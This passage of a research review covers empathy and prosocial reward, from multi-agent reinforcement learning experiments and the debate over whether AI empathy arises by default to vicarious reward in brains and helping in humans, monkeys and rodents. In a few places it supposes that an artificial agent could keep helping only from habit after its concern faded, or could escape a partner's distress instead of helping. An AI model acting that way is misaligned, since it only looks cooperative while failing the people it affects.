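| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Escape Room and Clean Up, groups whose agents estimated each other's rewards cooperated about as well as groups whose agents saw the true rewards. In Clean Up, the poorest inequity-averse agent earned more than twice as much with estimates as with true rewards. The inequity-averse agents using estimates each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Among benevolent agents that saw true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

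The inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards probably did better because their look-ahead gave cleaners credit for future apples, not because estimates are better than true rewards. Adding look-ahead roughly doubled their group's total in Clean Up. The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, though a designer could add it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that without it, an agent that eats an apple seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. A strong guilt penalty then stops agents from eating at all, so the researchers' tuning settled on a weak penalty for the true-reward group.

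In Escape Room, the group totals don't show how unfairly the rewards were divided. In every group that escaped, the same three agents lost points by pulling the lever in every episode, and the same two left. To share the losses more evenly, the researchers gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, and reduced the reward an agent got from new gains if it had been ahead. With this record, one inequity-averse group's total fell from 17 to about 13, but its lowest-scoring agent went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining about 1.3. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Exactly three of them pulled the lever on the first step only 18% of the time, as often as if each had decided independently.

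Results were worst in Commons Harvest, where the inequity-averse agents with true rewards fell into the idleness and mutual fining described earlier. They averaged −1,935, with a 95% interval of about 4,600 points on either side, so a few disastrous runs may account for most of that result. The inequity-averse agents with estimates avoided this collapse, but their tuning had selected a weaker envy penalty, which gave them less reason to fine others. With nine agents instead of seven, their average total was −5,735. One version of the benevolent agents, which used estimates in the reward, also did badly, averaging −1,604.

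In Commons Harvest, the poorest agent did best in a control group whose agents ignored each other, where it earned 31 points. These agents differed from ordinary selfish learners only in the scale of their own rewards. A relatively good outcome for the worst-off agent in this game is therefore not evidence of concern for others.

The same agents met in every episode, and all the agents in a group had the same kind of preference. The experiments show that agents can learn to cooperate without reading each other's rewards, but the experiments did not test how the agents would treat strangers or free riders.

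### When agents see only part of the map

In these experiments, every agent could see the whole map. In another version, each agent saw only the 15 × 15 squares around it, so another agent's record might show places the observer had never visited.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used reward estimates and the look-ahead earned nothing. Inaccurate estimates did not cause this, since their correlation with the true rewards was still between 0.98 and 0.99. Removing the look-ahead raised the group's total to 111 apples. Agents that used the true rewards earned 573 without the look-ahead and nothing with it.

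The look-ahead used the agent's value network to evaluate a situation from a small view of an unfamiliar part of the map. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the network's estimates of how well others could expect to do were wrong, and that the agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. An agent can therefore recognise nearly every reward another receives and still be badly wrong about how the other is doing, because that also depends on what happens next.

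Benevolent agents that used the estimates to weight their training updates still collected about 1,280 apples, roughly as many as with the full view. Adding memory raised this to 1,725. The researchers explain that an error in the weighting only adds noise to an action's credit, whereas an error in an inequity-averse agent's reward changes what the agent is trained to do.

### Does empathy arise by default?

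In all of these systems, a designer decided that the partner's state should count. Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that a basic form of empathy can arise without that decision, in mammals and possibly in AI.

A brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model, which predicts rewards from the brain's internal representation of a situation. A good representation uses the same concepts for similar events, whoever is involved, because separate versions for oneself and others could take twice the space and data. "I am eating chocolate" and "she is eating chocolate" therefore have similar representations, and a reward model that has learned to value the first may also assign some value to the second. This is an error by the standards of a selfish reward, but it makes someone else's pleasure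 rewarding to the agent.

Millidge predicts that such empathy would be stronger towards those the agent represents as similar to itself. This could strengthen or weaken an AI's empathy for humans. A system trained on human text may represent human experiences in detail, but one that runs in a data centre has little in common with a human body.

Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that further learning would remove the error. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who likes tofu may expect to like feta. After one bite, the child judges feta by its own taste. Similarly, someone who watches a friend eat tofu tastes nothing and stays hungry. The predicted reward does not arrive, and the reward model learns to distinguish eating tofu from watching someone else eat it.

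This could happen quickly. Suppose the model at first predicts a reward of 1 whenever anyone eats chocolate, and its prediction for other people falls by a tenth of its current value each time one of them eats and the agent gets no reward. After 20 such events, the prediction is only 0.12. The model can still predict the full reward when the agent itself eats chocolate, as long as its representation shows who is eating, which any useful model of the world must do.

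Byrnes accepts that thinking about a friend's happiness will always involve some of the same concepts as thinking about one's own, but he denies that this overlap is enough to motivate anyone for long. If it is, something specific must prevent the correction, and he wants proponents to say what. In a discussion below Millidge's essay, he suggests that the brain detects when a feeling comes from imagining someone else's situation and withholds the error signal.

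In that discussion, Millidge agreed that people often become desensitised to others' experiences, and proposed that other brain systems turn the initial signal into reward or penalty depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Millidge thus concedes much of Byrnes's point, because the lasting motivation would then depend on those other systems. Millidge also describes the effect as something designers could build on, not a solution to alignment.

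Flinching when someone else is hit may be an exception. Byrnes points out that tensing one's stomach unnecessarily does little harm, while failing to tense before a real blow can cause serious injury. People whose brains learn only slowly from such false alarms would keep flinching, but this doesn't explain why anyone would make an effort to help.

The artificial agents don't receive this correction because of how their designers trained them. Mohamed and colleagues fit each agent's reward model only to its own experience, so watching another agent eat an apple never produces an error. Yoshida and Man's decoder likewise learns only from the agent's own expressions. If either network had trained on the observer's own reward or energy while it watched others, the errors would have pushed it to distinguish the observer's experiences from those of others. These experiments therefore don't support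 the idea that empathy arises by default, but they show one way to supply the mechanism that Byrnes says is missing.

### Giving others what one would want oneself

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an early version of this approach, shows its weakness most plainly. It modifies a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The agent imagines swapping places with another agent and uses its own estimates to value the situation it would be in. It then chooses actions by a weighted average of that value and the value it expects for itself. At a selfishness setting of 1 it ignores the other agent, and at 0.5 it counts both equally.

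In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and each could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and at first survived for less time, because an injured cat left the room and was no longer a danger. In another test, a robot and a human could collect nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on, so all nine were worth 5.4 points to a single collector but 7.4 in total if split five and four. The robot and human divided the batteries most equally at a selfishness of 0.5.

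Both tests assume that the other agent has the same likes and dislikes as the robot. This is reasonable for injuries, which are bad for almost any body. But Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat does not. Their method follows the golden rule of treating others as you would want to be treated, but the cat needs the "platinum rule" of treating others as they want to be treated. They suggest counting only harms, which different agents are more likely to share, or letting the other agent signal when something bad has happened to it.

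The later methods have the same weakness. A self-referenced agent estimates what it would have earned in its partner's place, and a homeostatic agent assumes that its partner shows hunger the same way it does. Either agent could work hard to provide something its partner does not need, while its own signal indicated that the partner was doing well.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild difference in rewards in Clean Up, where two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple and the others earned 1. An agent that estimated the others' rewards could not detect this difference, because it valued everyone's apples at its own rate. Its group still did well. The poorest inequity-averse agent earned 224 points with estimated rewards, compared with 117 with true rewards.

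But agents that could read the true rewards didn't use them either. To raise the total reward, they should have left more apples to the two agents that valued them most, yet in every group those two ate about as many apples as the rest. The test therefore can't measure how much an agent loses by assuming that others share its values. It also didn't cover partners whose rewards come from entirely different events, since every agent wanted apples. The researchers acknowledge that an agent's model of its own reward is no help in that case.

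*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) tries to relax the assumption by learning from the partner's actions. Suppose an agent collects green pellets and its partner collects red ones. The partner turns left towards a red pellet, where the agent in its place would have gone down towards a green one. A second network, the Imagination Network, learns to change the partner's view as little as possible while making the agent's own best action match the partner's. Here it swaps the colours, so the agent can value the partner's red pellets as it values its own green ones.

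The researchers used these estimates in agents trained on a weighted sum of their own and their partner's rewards. In two games, the agent could open a door for its partner by pressing a button, but lost 1 point for doing so. The partner was locked behind the door in one game, and one of the partner's pellets was behind it in the other. Agents with the Imagination Network opened the doors at high rates. Agents using an earlier method wrongly inferred that the partner disliked having the door to the pellet open, and they opened it less often.

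Actions can also mislead the network. In the second game, the network sometimes turned the button, which was in front of the door, into one of the agent's own pellets. The partner could not use the button, but when it moved towards the door, it looked as if it was moving towards something it wanted.

The method needs partners whose behavior stays fixed and whose goals have some counterpart among the agent's own. It also needs a separate Imagination Network for each partner, so an agent that has learned what one partner wants must still watch a new partner before it can help in the same way.

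## Vicarious reward in human and monkey brains

The designer of an artificial agent decides how much its partner's reward counts toward the agent's own. In people and monkeys, researchers have to test whether such a coupling exists. They study vicarious reward, an observer's reward response to something good happening to someone else. Some record brain activity while a person or monkey watches another receive money or juice. Others test whether people and monkeys with brain damage can still learn to reward others.

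### Measuring vicarious reward

Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Researchers typically compare brain activity when the participant watches someone else win money with activity when nobody wins, then do the same for the participant's own winnings. They focus mainly on two areas. The ventral striatum, deep in the brain, responds strongly to personal rewards such as money and food, especially in its nucleus accumbens. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower middle of the forehead, tracks how valuable an outcome is.

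Lockwood (2016), in *The anatomy of empathy*, distinguishes conjunction analyses, which researchers use to find areas that respond both to one's own reward and to someone else's, from interaction analyses, which they use to find areas that respond more to someone else's reward than to one's own. Studies of other people's pain have mostly used conjunction analyses, while studies of reward have mostly used interaction analyses. This may partly explain why empathy for pain looks more like a shared response than vicarious reward does.

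Even an area that responds both to one's own reward and to another's need not carry a single reward signal, because the smallest unit a scanner measures contains a great many neurons. Chang and colleagues recorded from single neurons in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. They found some neurons that responded selectively to the monkey's own reward and others to its partner's. In a scanner, a mixture of the two would look like one area that responds to both rewards.

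A shared area may also do something more general than register reward. Lockwood cites a study in which part of the anterior cingulate responded to unexpected rewards both for other people and for a computer. In another study, people born unable to feel pain showed activity in the anterior cingulate when they saw others suffering, although they had no pain of their own to relive.

### Twenty-five studies combined

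*Common and distinct neural correlates of personal and vicarious reward* (Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki, 2015) combined 25 studies of vicarious reward, with 575 participants, and compared them with 42 studies of personal reward. In the vicarious studies, participants saw others receive money, praise, pleasant touch or good news. The analysis mapped where the studies' reported peaks of brain activity clustered more than chance would predict.

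Personal and vicarious reward both consistently activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The nucleus accumbens responded consistently only to personal reward, and significantly more than it did to vicarious reward. Vicarious reward produced more activity than personal reward in areas people use to think about what others believe and want.

Morelli and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may compute the value of an outcome regardless of who receives it. But the studies of personal and vicarious reward scanned mostly different people, and the method compares only the locations of peak activity. It therefore cannot show that one person's brain measures both rewards on the same scale, as an agent with a coupling weight does. Several of the vicarious reward studies also used a plain cross on a screen as their control condition, so some of the activity they reported could come from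 reading or looking at pictures.

The researchers considered several reasons for the missing response in the nucleus accumbens. This area often responds when people anticipate a reward, but the analysis covered only outcomes. This cannot fully explain the result, because outcomes did activate the area when the reward was personal. Another possible reason is that participants in most of the vicarious studies only watched, and the nucleus accumbens may respond more to rewards that people get through their own actions. People may also register that a stranger's win is good without feeling much excitement about it.

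### Liking, similarity and closeness

The combined analysis left out studies in which participants disliked, envied or competed with the person rewarded. It also left out an influential 2009 experiment by Mobbs and colleagues, because the full set of brain coordinates was unavailable. As Lockwood describes it, participants watched videos of two game-show contestants answering questions about their social and political views. One gave socially desirable answers and the other gave undesirable ones. The participants then watched both contestants play a card-guessing game for money, and afterward played it themselves.

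The ventral striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex responded more when the likeable contestant won than when the unlikeable one did. Of these areas, only the ventral striatum also responded when the participants played for themselves. The experiment recorded activity over whole blocks of play, so it could not separate the response to hoping for a win from the response to seeing one. Lockwood notes that studies that separated the two have sometimes found no overlap in the striatum between responses to one's own rewards and responses to other people's.

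A likeable contestant may also seem more similar to the viewer. *Empathic responses to unknown others are modulated by shared behavioural traits* (2020) separated liking from similarity by asking 24 participants about two players they did not know. Participants reported more vicarious reward for one player than the other the more their own behavior resembled that player's rather than the other's (r = 0.61). The correlation was still 0.53 after the researchers removed the effect of liking. This fits Millidge's prediction that empathy is stronger towards those an agent represents as similar to itself.

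In *Win for your kin*, Spaans, Burke and colleagues (2018) studied a much closer relationship. Twenty mothers guessed the results of computerised coin flips to win or lose money for themselves, their best friend or their teenage child. The nucleus accumbens responded more to wins than to losses, with no significant difference between the three recipients. But the mothers' median enjoyment of winning, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 9 for their child, 7 for their friend and 6.5 for themselves. Mothers who said they enjoyed their own wins over losses more also had a larger nucleus accumbens response to them, but the study found no such correlation for wins on behalf of a friend or child.

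The experiment had no stranger for comparison, so it cannot show that closeness caused the response. It also had no condition in which a correct guess benefited nobody. The mothers won money only when they guessed correctly, so satisfaction at being right could have produced the same activity whoever received the money.

In *I am happy for us* (Brandner, Güroğlu and Crone, 2020), thirty young adults chose between two curtains, which revealed winnings for themselves and for their mother, their father or a stranger. They rated winning for their mother and father at 5.0 and 4.8 out of 7, and winning for the stranger at 3.1. But when only the other person won, the response in the nucleus accumbens did not differ significantly between mother, father and stranger (p = 0.60). Disappointment at winning nothing themselves may have hidden some of the participants' response to the other person's gain.

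When the researchers averaged all the outcomes, the ventral striatum was more active on trials with a parent than on trials with the stranger. That average includes trials in which the parent won nothing, so the difference could reflect greater interest in playing with family rather than pleasure at a parent's winnings.

The evidence that striatal responses depend on relationships therefore comes from small studies with partly inconsistent results. Self-reports are more consistent and imply a different coupling weight for each partner. Such partner-specific weights would be a poor starting point for the transfer test, since concern for a friend or child need not extend to a stranger. The gambling games cannot show whether people with stronger responses help more, because chance decided who won.

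### Learning which actions reward someone else

People who want to help others have to learn which actions help. Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, describe this as prosocial learning. For example, someone who returns a dropped notebook and sees the owner's relief may become more likely to do something similar again.

Researchers model this with the same mathematics they use for learning about one's own rewards. The learner compares each outcome with what it expected, and the difference is the prediction error:

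prediction error = outcome − expected outcome

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose a person expects 50 points from choosing a symbol and gets 100. The prediction error is +50, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the expectation rises to 60. If the symbol had yielded nothing, the error would have been −50 and the expectation would have fallen to 40. In prosocial learning the outcome goes to someone else, but the learner still updates its own expectations.

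Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, used a typical task. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one that yielded 100 points 75% of the time and one that did so 25% of the time. In some blocks the points earned money for the participant, and in others for an anonymous second player. In the rest, the points appeared on the screen but earned nobody money, which shows how well people learn when no money is at stake.

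An earlier imaging study with this task found that activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate, at the lower end of the region, tracked prediction errors when people learned for someone else, but not when they learned for themselves or for no one. Imaging cannot establish whether people need this area to learn, so researchers have also studied the effects of damage to it.

### Monkeys that kept old habits of giving

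Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020), in *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, tested six monkeys before and after three of them had surgery. Each monkey sat near a familiar partner and saw a shape on a screen. The shape's orientation indicated whether juice would go to the monkey itself, to its partner or to neither. The monkey accepted the offer by moving its eyes to a target, or rejected it by looking away early. The researchers measured prosocial preference as the share of offers to the partner that a monkey accepted, minus the share of offers to neither that it accepted.

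All six monkeys learned to favour their partners. The researchers then destroyed neurons in the anterior cingulate of three monkeys and retested all six, first with the familiar shape and then with a new one.

| Test | Three monkeys without surgery | Three monkeys with lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference before surgery or rest | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Average preference afterwards, familiar shape | 0.14 | 0.06 |
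| Monkeys that favoured their partner with a new shape | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The monkeys with lesions still favoured their partners when they saw the familiar shape, although apparently less than before. With the new shape, none formed a reliable preference in 40 sessions. But they quickly learned which orientation meant juice for themselves, so they had not lost the ability to learn in general.

Lockwood and colleagues conclude that learning which acts help others and preferring to help are separate processes, and that only the first depends on the anterior cingulate. Basile and colleagues suggest that the familiar shape may instead have become attractive through habit, so the monkeys kept accepting the offers without still valuing the partner's juice. Either way, testing these monkeys only with familiar cues would have made them look helpful and hidden what they had lost. A trained artificial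 agent could likewise keep helping in familiar situations after its reward stopped depending on its partner, but be unable to learn new ways to help.

It is also unclear which ability the lesion impaired. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have been unable to associate the new shape with another monkey, whether or not they valued that monkey's reward. For artificial agents, this would be called a failure of cognitive rather than affective empathy. When a jar replaced the partner, two of the monkeys with lesions showed a weak but reliable preference for sending juice to it. This odd result complicates both explanations, because the two monkeys could evidently tell an offer to give juice from an offer of nothing, at least when no other monkey was there.

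The evidence is weak because each group had only three monkeys. One of the unoperated monkeys also failed to form a preference for the new shape. If two of the six monkeys would have learned regardless of surgery, there was a one-in-five chance that both would be in the unoperated group.

### People with prefrontal damage

Gueguen and colleagues had a much larger sample. They compared 28 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 21 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. In this study the ventromedial area included the subgenual anterior cingulate and part of the neighbouring cingulate gyrus.

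The patients with ventromedial damage chose the better symbol 57% of the time when the points went to the other player, which was not clearly above chance (p = 0.057). They did better when the points went to nobody, a gap that neither comparison group showed. Both of those groups learned better for themselves than for no one, but the ventromedial patients did not, so the damage affected more than learning for others.

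The researchers also estimated separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. After good outcomes, the patients updated their expectations less for the other player than for no one. After bad outcomes, they updated more for the other player than for themselves. If a person's learning rate were 0.1 after good outcomes and 0.3 after bad ones, for example, their expectation would settle at around 50 points instead of 75 for the 75% symbol, and around 10 instead of 25 for the 25% symbol. The gap between the symbols would shrink from 50 points to 40, making the better one harder to pick out.

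Among all 49 patients, those with damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate learned less from good outcomes for the other player, relative to good outcomes for no one. This area overlapped with the one that had tracked prediction errors for others in the earlier imaging study. The location is less certain than this overlap suggests, because nearly all the patients had a type of bleeding that tends to damage the same areas together.

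The three groups reported similar levels of empathy on a questionnaire, so a person can report ordinary concern for others and still struggle to learn what benefits those others. The patients learned better in blocks that paid nobody than in blocks that paid the other player, though they could earn no money for themselves in either. Indifference to the other player does not easily explain this difference.

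However, healthy people's success at this task is weak evidence of concern for others. They chose the better symbol about as often for the other player as for no one, which suggests that seeing points on a screen was enough to make them try. They learned faster from good outcomes when someone else benefited, but this did not make their choices noticeably more accurate.

### Brain activity and motive

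A response to someone else's reward can have several causes. Brandner and colleagues distinguish vicarious joy, which is happiness about another person's good experience, from "warm glow", a good feeling about oneself. A mother might also be pleased when her child wins money because she will have to give the child less. Any of these could make the outcome rewarding to her, and a brain scan does not show which one did.

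Experimenters can change people's motives and look for a difference in brain activity. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* (2022) reanalysed data from 31 people who made decisions about helping, either out of empathy alone or with a monetary bonus as well. The anterior cingulate and the anterior insula, an area that also responds to other people's pain, were more active without the bonus, while an area associated with understanding other people's thoughts was more active with it. The analysis used a lenient statistical threshold. More importantly, the researchers knew that the motives differed because they had added the bonus themselves. All of these areas are active in many other situations, so we could not tell from the same activity in a new person why that person helped.

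Behavior can be just as ambiguous. In an earlier experiment that Basile and colleagues describe, monkeys preferred giving juice to a partner over giving it to neither monkey. But they also preferred getting juice alone over both getting it. The first choice implies a positive coupling weight and the second a negative one, so no fixed weight explains both. Inequity aversion predicts the opposite choice in each case. Both preferences disappeared when a jar replaced the partner, which shows that the monkeys were responding to the partner but not that they wished it well.

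These tasks also lacked the options that would best reveal a motive. Participants in the study by Gueguen and colleagues could not decline to play for the other player, and they gave up nothing by earning points for that player. They could raise the displayed score only by choosing a symbol. The other player was a member of the research team, so participants learned from a signal that they only believed was linked to a stranger's earnings. Experiments in which people and rodents can either relieve another's distress or escape from it come closer to the manipulation test.

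## Helping or looking away: how people and rodents respond to another's distress

A person who finds someone else's pain unpleasant may end that feeling by helping or by leaving, but only helping benefits the person in pain. An agent whose reward falls when it perceives its partner's distress has the same two options, and it would fail the manipulation test if it left.

Psychologists distinguish two emotional responses to another's suffering. Personal distress is the observer's own discomfort, such as feeling alarmed or upset, and it gives the observer a reason to end that discomfort in whatever way is easiest. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes empathic concern as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need", such as sympathy. According to psychologist Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern makes people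 want to help for the other person's sake.

### How to identify a motive

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define altruism as motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare, and egoism as motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing one's own. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. People who help only to relieve their own distress are using help as a means, and will relieve it another way if they find an easier one.

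Enjoying helping someone does not make the help egoistic. People tend to be pleased when they achieve any goal, including benefiting someone else, so the pleasure may be a by-product.

To find out why people help, an experimenter has to let them obtain the personal benefit without helping. Batson and Shaw illustrate this with a story about two colleagues. Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank one morning, and Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime she gets two tickets from her father, and she invites John. Since she no longer needs Frank to get to the concert, her choice makes it clear that the concert was her goal.

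### Batson's escape experiments

In the first experiment of *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (Batson, Duncan and colleagues, 1981), 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine, really an actor on videotape, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks during a memory task and finding them very hard to bear. The experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

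Half of the students could escape easily because they had already seen the two rounds they had agreed to watch. The others would have to keep watching if they refused to help. The researchers also varied empathy by making Elaine's values and interests look either similar to the student's own or different.

If people help only to relieve their own distress, students should help less when they can leave, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes them care about Elaine, students who feel a lot of empathy should help even when they can leave, because leaving doesn't help her.

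In the second experiment, 48 students took a placebo capsule before watching Elaine. The researchers told some that it would cause feelings of warmth and sensitivity, and others that it would cause uneasiness. Students who attributed their warm feelings to the capsule saw their response to Elaine as mainly distress, while those who attributed their uneasiness to it saw their response as mainly empathic concern. The table shows how many students offered to take Elaine's place.

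| Students | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| First experiment, high empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Second experiment, mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second experiment, mainly empathic concern | 83% | 58% |

When they could leave, most students with low empathy or mainly personal distress did, while those with high empathy or mainly empathic concern usually stayed and helped. Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one student. The gap between 18% and 91% (2 of 11 students versus 10 of 11) is much harder to attribute to chance.

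### Selfish explanations of the results

In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview of this research, describes the desire to reduce one's own distress as the most popular egoistic explanation of helping. Its defenders might argue that the students could leave the room but could not stop thinking about Elaine, and that those who felt the most empathy may have expected the memory to bother them most. Later experiments therefore varied how easily participants expected to forget the person in need. Those with high empathy still tended to help when they expected to forget.

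People may also help to avoid guilt, which the escape experiments did not rule out. Batson and colleagues later gave some participants an excuse by telling them that most other people had refused to help. Those with low empathy then helped much less often, but the excuse had little effect on those with high empathy.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Highly empathic participants helped less if they believed that a drug would temporarily keep their mood from changing. Batson's group replied with experiments in which highly empathic participants helped even when they expected something else to improve their mood soon. The two results are hard to reconcile, so mood may explain some empathic helping.

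A different objection is that the helper and the person in need may not be psychologically separate. Batson and Shaw's definitions depend on people perceiving a difference between themselves and others. If feeling close to someone blurs that difference, helping them may partly be a way of helping oneself. This is a plausible explanation for the first experiment, where the researchers created empathy through similarity. It is less plausible for the second, where they changed only how students interpreted their feelings.

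This last objection matters less for a coupled agent. An agent that treated its partner's welfare as its own would still have a reason to help instead of looking away, even if its motive did not count as altruism.

### Rats that avoid shocking others

*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied whether rats would give up food to spare another rat pain. Nine rats learned to press a lever for a sugar pellet. In the test, another rat sat behind a mesh divider, and a sound before each trial indicated what pressing would do. On 75% of trials, pressing only delivered the pellet. On 12.5% it also shocked the rat that pressed, and on the remaining 12.5% it shocked the neighbour. If the rat did not press within five seconds, the lever withdrew and neither rat received anything.

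The rats pressed less often and more slowly when pressing would shock their neighbour than when it was harmless. They held back significantly more when they would be shocked themselves.

The researchers also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where its release typically rises when events turn out better than expected. Dopamine rose when rats held back and spared their neighbour, but less than when they spared themselves.

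In another experiment, eight different rats had no control over what happened. Sounds and lights signalled whether a pellet, a shock or nothing was coming, and to which side of the box. When the neighbour was shocked, dopamine rose in the watching rat. Lichtenberg and colleagues think the rise more likely reflects relief than pleasure in the other rat's pain, because each shock to the neighbour was one the watching rat had avoided. Without that explanation, the rise might suggest a negative coupling weight.

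Dopamine rose less when the shock went to an empty compartment than when it went to the neighbour, although the rat was just as safe. The researchers suggest that the neighbour's reaction confirmed where the shock had gone, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out a response to the neighbour's pain itself. Pellets for the neighbour produced no more dopamine than pellets delivered to an empty compartment, so there was no sign of vicarious reward.

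### Giving up one pellet but not two

The rats in Lichtenberg's lever experiment had to go without food to spare their neighbour. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, reduced this sacrifice by offering two levers that each delivered one pellet. They first recorded which lever each rat preferred. For the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also shocked the rat's cagemate in the adjacent compartment. The 24 rats in the main group, half of them female, had each received four shocks themselves beforehand.

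The researchers counted a rat as having switched if it moved away from its preferred lever more than chance would explain.

| Condition | Rats tested | Rats that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks a cagemate | 24 | 9 |
| No shocks | 14 | 1 |
| Cagemate receives shocks unrelated to the lever | 8 | 0 |
| Preferred lever shocks an unfamiliar rat | 12 | 2 |
| Rat has never been shocked itself | 14 | 2 |
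| Shock lever gives two pellets, the other gives one | 7 | 3 |
| Shock lever gives three pellets, the other gives one | 11 | 0 |

A cagemate's distress alone did not make rats switch levers. When the shocks were unrelated to the rats' choices, none of them switched, even though the cagemates showed similar distress. In the main group, the nine rats that switched used the shock lever 25% to 80% less than before. A few rats sometimes stopped pressing either lever, and one of them missed more than half of its free choices.

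Some rats gave up one extra pellet to avoid shocking their neighbour, but none gave up two. This gives a rough upper limit on how much the other rat's pain mattered to them, although the groups were small.

Concern for strangers is harder to judge. As a group, the rats paired with unfamiliar victims shifted away from the shock lever, and the size of their shift was not significantly different from the main group's. But only two individual rats clearly switched.

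Another 21 rats practised until they chose one lever more than 80% of the time. As a group, they did not switch significantly when that lever began to shock their neighbour. Habit may have preserved this harmful action, just as it may have kept Basile's monkeys giving after their motive for it had weakened.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues caution that their results do not show altruism. A rat that has been shocked may switch levers because it finds another rat's reaction unpleasant or takes it as a warning of danger to itself. Rats also switch levers to avoid loud noises and bright lights. Temporarily inactivating the anterior cingulate cortex reduced switching, but the motive remains unclear because the area could be needed for feeling distress at another's pain or for feeling concern for the other rat.

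The rats could not leave, much like Batson's students in the difficult-escape condition. Switching levers spared the neighbour and ended any unpleasant sounds, so a rat would be expected to switch whether it wanted to help the neighbour or only to stop the sounds.

The review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version by Hess and colleagues in which rats had to give up more to spare another rat a shock. They chose between a lever that delivered food along with a shock to the other rat and one that delivered neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no sex difference.

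### Rescue when escape is possible

Rats free other rats from traps. *Why help others* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) reviews experiments in which most rats opened a container holding a trapped cagemate before one that held food. The rats may have wanted company more than to help. To test this, researchers put a rat in water and let a second rat release it into a separate dry compartment, so the two could not meet. The second rat still learned to release it, and did so faster over time. It became slower when the wet compartment was empty or contained a toy rat.

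Another experiment in the review is the closest rodent equivalent of Batson's design. Some rats could leave a trapped rat and enter a dark room, while for others the room was closed. Rats that could enter the room took longer to free the trapped rat. This fits personal distress, because leaving gave them an alternative to helping. But rats are attracted to dark places, so the room might have delayed them even if they felt no distress.

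Mice could also leave in an experiment by Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*. They placed three pups on the far side of a shallow pool, which mice dislike entering. They tested ten mothers and ten females that had never given birth but had lived with a mother and her litter. Both groups avoided the water more as it got deeper when there were no pups across it. When there were pups, the females that had never given birth kept crossing, and at the greatest depth, 20 mm, they did better than the mothers.

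A mouse that only wanted to avoid discomfort could have stayed on its own side, although it might still have heard or smelled the pups. Crossing is therefore better evidence of a motive to approach than pressing a different lever is. That motive may be specific to caring for pups, which female mice commonly carry back to the nest, so it may not extend to an adult in trouble.

Prokofeva and colleagues argue that a test of altruism should require a measurable sacrifice from the helper. Batson and Shaw reject sacrifice as a criterion, because people may give up a great deal to avoid shame or win admiration, and may comfort a friend without giving up anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* notes that philosophers and scientists use "altruism" in many different senses. The sacrifice a coupled agent will accept helps to measure its coupling weight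 but does not reveal its motive.

### Mice that pull an unconscious cagemate's tongue

*Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour that looks even more like deliberate rescue. Mice placed with an anaesthetised cagemate sniffed it, groomed it and licked its eyes, but spent the most time pulling its tongue with their teeth. Anaesthetised mice could turn themselves upright again sooner when another mouse was present. Pinching the tongue also woke them sooner, while pinching a hind paw or the back did not.

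Tongue pulling therefore benefits the unconscious mouse, but this does not show that the other mouse intends to help. Cao and colleagues mention that an animal that cannot get away may help because of its own distress. Batson and Shaw would call an automatic response neither altruistic nor egoistic, because it has no goal.

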